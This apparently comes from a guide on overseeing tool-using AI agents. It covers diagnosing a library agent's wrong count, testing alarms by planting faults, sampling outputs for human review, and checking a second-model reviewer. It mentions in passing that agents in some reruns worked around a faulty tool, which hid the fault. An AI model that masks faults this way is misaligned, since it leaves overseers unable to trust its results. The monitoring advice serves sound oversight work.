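Varying the model also takes more than one run, since the same model may choose differently each time. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a program that reruns one step many times and compares the range of outcomes. Even then, a successful rerun doesn't prove that the tool works correctly. When Yang and colleagues applied this method to 67 tasks that had failed after the path altered a call, 12 succeeded in at least one rerun, although the path was still faulty. The agent presumably found a way around the fault in these cases. The overseer should therefore compare the models' calls as well as their final answers.

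#### One wrong answer, four possible causes

Suppose the library's agent reports 9,480 astronomy books in Polish. The record shows that it called `count_records` with the language "Polish" and received 9,480, the count for all languages. The agent reported the result accurately, so the error must have occurred earlier. The table shows what the overseer would find under each explanation.

| Test | Model at fault | Current description at fault | Agent's old copy at fault | Tool at fault |
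|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call with "Polish" | 9,480 | 9,480 | 9,480 | 9,480 |
| Repeat it with "pol" | 212 | 212 | 212 | 9,480 |
| Value in the current description | "pol" | "Polish" | "pol" | "Polish" |
| Value in the agent's copy | "pol" | "Polish" | "Polish" | "Polish" |
| Value that other models choose | Mostly "pol" | Mostly "Polish" | Mostly "Polish" | Mostly "Polish" |

Repeating the original call can't distinguish between the four explanations. If "pol" returns 212, the filter works and the agent sent the wrong value. The overseer can then check the two descriptions to see whether the agent had the right instructions. If "pol" also returns 9,480, the overseer should try several other languages and spellings before blaming the tool, because the tool might accept a form nobody has tried.

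If the model ignored a correct description, the cause may be an old note in its memory. The overseer can test this by running the task again without the note. Correcting the model's choice would not stop the server from returning the count for the whole collection when it receives a value it doesn't recognize. Wu distinguishes the trigger of a failure from the flaws that spread and hide it, and found that failures came back when a repair dealt only with the trigger. The library should therefore also make the server reject unrecognized values.

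### Breaking a tool to test an alarm

When a check never reports a problem, the tool may be working correctly or the check may be broken. Wu found that 67 automated checks had been passing for months without testing anything. Their code was in a field that the checking program didn't read, so the program ran empty text each time and reported success. Wu discovered this after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught, and seeing the check pass anyway.

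The library could test its alarms in a similar way:

1. In a test copy of the system, make the server drop the `language` filter.
2. Confirm that the Polish count has changed from 212 to 9,480.
3. Check that the alarm goes off and that a person receives the message.
4. Restore the filter and check that the alarm stays quiet.

The second step matters because a deliberate fault may have no effect. Yang and colleagues combined seven faults with 24 test inputs, but only 30 of the 168 combinations changed what the program received. Their method correctly identified all 30 and raised no alarm for the other 138. Someone expecting 168 alarms would have wrongly concluded that the method missed most faults.

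An alarm can also go off without reaching anyone. During a nine-hour outage in Wu's system, a quiet-hours setting that also blocked the emergency channel silenced one alarm, and another alarm only wrote a warning to a log.

Owotogbe and colleagues suggest drawing tests from their list of faults, which includes false success messages and results in the wrong format. One test of each kind is a start, but it gives little evidence of how often the alarm will work. An alarm that catches only 74% of faults would still catch ten out of ten about 5% of the time, so ten successes are compatible with missing about a quarter of similar faults. The tests also don't measure how well the alarm catches faults that nobody thought to include.

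### Choosing which outputs people read

Wu's owner could read most of what the system sent and set aside 30 minutes a week to review it as a user would. An overseer with thousands of outputs a day has to sample them. The right sample size depends on whether the aim is to estimate an error rate or to find rare errors.

A few hundred outputs are enough to estimate what share are wrong. Taraghi and colleagues sampled 339 of 2,875 bug reports, which gives a margin of error of at most five percentage points at 95% confidence. Finding rare errors requires reading more outputs. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only 0.1% are wrong, the chance falls to 26%.

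An overseer who reads only the outputs an alarm flags would miss the errors it can't detect. Yang and colleagues took a random sample from each of their method's verdicts, and two people labeled the samples without seeing the verdicts. An overseer can do the same with flagged and unflagged outputs. The table gives an invented example for one week.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 200 | 9,800 |
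| Outputs read | 50 | 50 |
| Errors found | 20 | 1 |
| Estimated errors among all outputs | 80 | 196 |

Most of the estimated errors are among the outputs that raised no alarm, but the estimate of 196 is very uncertain because it is based on only one error. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to more than 1,000. The overseer should therefore spend most of any extra reading time on unflagged outputs, including some from every tool so that rarely used tools are checked too.

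A reader may see nothing odd about a count of 9,480 Polish astronomy books, so for some of the sample, the reader should look at the raw result and check the answer against another source, such as the library's public website.

A second model can help choose what to read. Wu's system used one to review the previous day's output, and it found real problems, including a false statement. But the reviewer also had two bugs, and it once reported that a text had been cut short when it had only been given part of the text. The overseer should test such a reviewer by planting errors, as with any other alarm, and should select part of the sample at random instead of letting the model choose all of it.

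An overseer who only samples outputs will miss any that never arrived, such as the analysis from Wu's unscheduled daily job. The overseer also needs a list of the reports and messages that should arrive each day, which a simple program can compare with what users received.
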